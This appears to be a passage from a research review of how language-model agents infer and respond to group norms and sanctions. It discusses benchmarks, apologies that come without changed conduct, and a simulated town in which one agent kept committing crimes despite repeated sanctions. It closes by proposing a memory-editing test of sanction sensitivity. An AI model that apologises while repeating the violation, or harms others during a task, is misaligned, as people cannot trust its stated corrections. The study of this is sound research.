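*SCENE* also reports that the two strongest models broke the norm less often after their first violation if they had seen more examples of compliance before it. The correlations were −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and close to zero for the other models. This may reflect learning from examples, but it could also happen without learning, because some norms suit a model's usual style better than others. When a norm suits its style, a model would tend to violate it later, after seeing more examples, and less often after that.

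Compliance was higher when the norm matched the models' usual style. Across all six models, it was 99.3 per cent when the group preferred informal forms of address and 64.3 per cent when it preferred formal ones. Testing opposite norms shows when a model only appears to have adapted.

In some of the chats, another member breaks the norm and is sanctioned before the tested model acts. Comparing these with the other chats would show whether models learn from sanctions on others when the evidence stays in the transcript. NormGym cannot test this, and Jacniacki and Bilski do not report the comparison.

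### Apologies and later conduct

*SCENE*'s repair rate counts an apology as a repair, so it combines what a model says with what it does next. Suppose a model receives 100 sanctions and apologises after 80, but breaks the norm again at the next opportunity in 45 of those 80 cases. Its repair rate would still be 80 per cent. The judging model is also instructed to record relapses, and cases where the tested model complies later without apologising, but *SCENE* reports no results for either.

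A model could apologise without having inferred which norm it broke. Apologies often follow criticism in ordinary conversation, so a model trained on human text might apologise whenever somebody complains. A researcher could test this by having the group criticise messages that comply with the norm. If the model apologises as often for these as for real violations, it is responding to the criticism alone. If it then stops doing what the group had approved of, the false sanction has also changed its conduct.

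Experimenters have to measure conduct the next time the norm applies. If the norm concerns how to answer factual questions, they have to ask the model another factual question after the criticism, because silence doesn't show whether its answers would change. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026), which concerns agents in a deployed online forum, describes repair as visible in an agent's return to the discussion, its response and its public adjustment. An agent can return and apologize without adjusting anything.

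NormGym separates what agents say from what they do more fully, because Li and colleagues score the written belief and the violations separately. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off short of full accuracy, while the violations continued. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol had the correct norm, it failed in 9.3 per cent of the café episodes. An accurate statement of the norm is therefore good evidence that an agent has identified the forbidden conduct, but compliance has to be measured from its actions.

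### An agent that kept offending

An agent that ignores sanctions may still understand them. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten agents that all used the same Grok model but had different character profiles. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate or rob one another or set fire to buildings. Victims and witnesses could report these crimes, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction.

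In the study that allowed reports from anywhere in town, one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, or one turn. Of the eight sanctions with no later crime, seven came in the last two hours of a run, when little time was left to offend.

Anchor had instructions in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations", and in its written reasoning it treated reports as further conflict. The sanctions conflicted with these instructions, so its behaviour doesn't show that it failed to connect the sanctions with its crimes.

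On average, agents also gained more influence from crime than they lost through sanctions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 from a proven report. Crime would therefore be a losing strategy only if an agent expected proven reports for more than 38 per cent of its crimes, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third. The average penalty per crime was about 69 points when a signed record of every action supplied the proof, and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses. A fair test of whether Anchor could respond to sanctions would raise the average penalty above 80 points and apply the same sanctions to an agent whose profile did not encourage conflict.

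The other nine agents may have been more responsive. In an earlier study with the same town, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 when witnesses supplied the proof, and 9 when the signed record did. But agents in that study could report crimes only at the police station, and over five runs they filed just 43 reports in the witness condition and 11 in the signed-record condition. The prompts described each system of enforcement, including that the signed record always proved a reported crime. The agents may have been responding to that description more than to any sanction they had received or seen.

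Punishment can even be followed by less cooperation. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared language-model groups with human ones in a game where members contribute to a shared fund. Letting members pay to punish one another usually raises contributions among people, but it lowered them for four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible. Contributions fell furthest among the models that punished most. This correlation does not show whether more punishment caused the larger drops, since falling contributions also give members more reason to punish.

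The agents in these studies knew the rules or payoffs of their game, so the studies examine how agents respond to punishment, not whether they can infer a hidden norm.

### Adding one sanction to an agent's memory

The sanction sensitivity described in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* has a formal definition that researchers could turn into a more direct test. Let m be an agent's memory, c its present situation and a an act that it might choose. Let e be an added memory in which someone did something similar to a in the same situation and received the sanction s. The agent is contextually sanction sensitive to s if adding e lowers the probability of a:

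P(a | c, m + e) < P(a | c, m)

In the theory, two descriptions of an act are "similar" for a given model if swapping one for the other in the description of the situation hardly changes what the model predicts next. Specifically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they are identical, must stay below a chosen limit ε.

In the original notation, the tested agent also delivered the remembered sanction. But the theory covers everyone who learns of a sanction, so a test could equally use a sanction that someone else delivered.

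The test runs the same model in the same situation with the same earlier memories, with and without one added memory, so any change in behaviour is due to that memory. But the added memory contains both an act and a reaction to it, and the act alone may have an effect, because the theory also expects agents to follow precedent. Isolating the effect of the sanction therefore requires another run in which the added memory contains the same act but no reaction.

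Suppose that a researcher runs a newcomer many times in the café and records how often it leaves by the bottom door. The probabilities here are invented:

| Added memory | Probability of using the bottom door |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Someone used the bottom door and nobody reacted | 0.56 |
| Someone used the bottom door and another member criticised them | 0.20 |
| Someone sat by the window and nobody reacted | 0.50 |
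| Someone sat by the window and another member criticised them | 0.45 |

The agent meets the definition, since the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.20. The criticism itself has a larger effect, 0.36, because the unpunished example had raised the probability to 0.56. Criticism of an unrelated act lowers it by only 0.05, which suggests that criticism makes the agent slightly more cautious in general. The remaining 0.31 depends on criticism of this particular act. If criticising someone for sitting by the window had also lowered the probability by 0.36, the agent would be responding to disapproval of any kind.

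Small changes to the memory would test other explanations. The researcher could name a different critic to see whether the agent's response depends on who delivers the sanction. Making the newcomer the one criticised, with the wording otherwise unchanged, would show whether models really learn more from their own violations, without the confounding difference between text and images in NormGym. Adding several examples and varying the share that drew criticism would show whether the agent responds to the rate of punishment or just to the presence of a sanction.

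A reinforcement-learning agent normally needs more training before a changed record of sanctions can affect it. For a language-model agent, the record can be part of the prompt, so a researcher can add a false sanction, observe its effect, remove it and start again. Only that agent sees the change, so the added sanction remains false by the group's own standard.

A researcher would need many samples for each version. With 400 per version and probabilities near one half, the standard error of a difference is about 0.035, which is too large to establish a general caution of 0.05 with confidence. In the theory's terms, editing the memory can change explicit norms, which an agent takes from its context, but not implicit norms, which are stored in its network. If a model already avoids an act because of its training, one more sanction may change little, and the researcher could mistake a strong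 existing norm for insensitivity to sanctions. Arbitrary norms like NormGym's reduce this risk because the model has less reason to prefer one door to another before the test.
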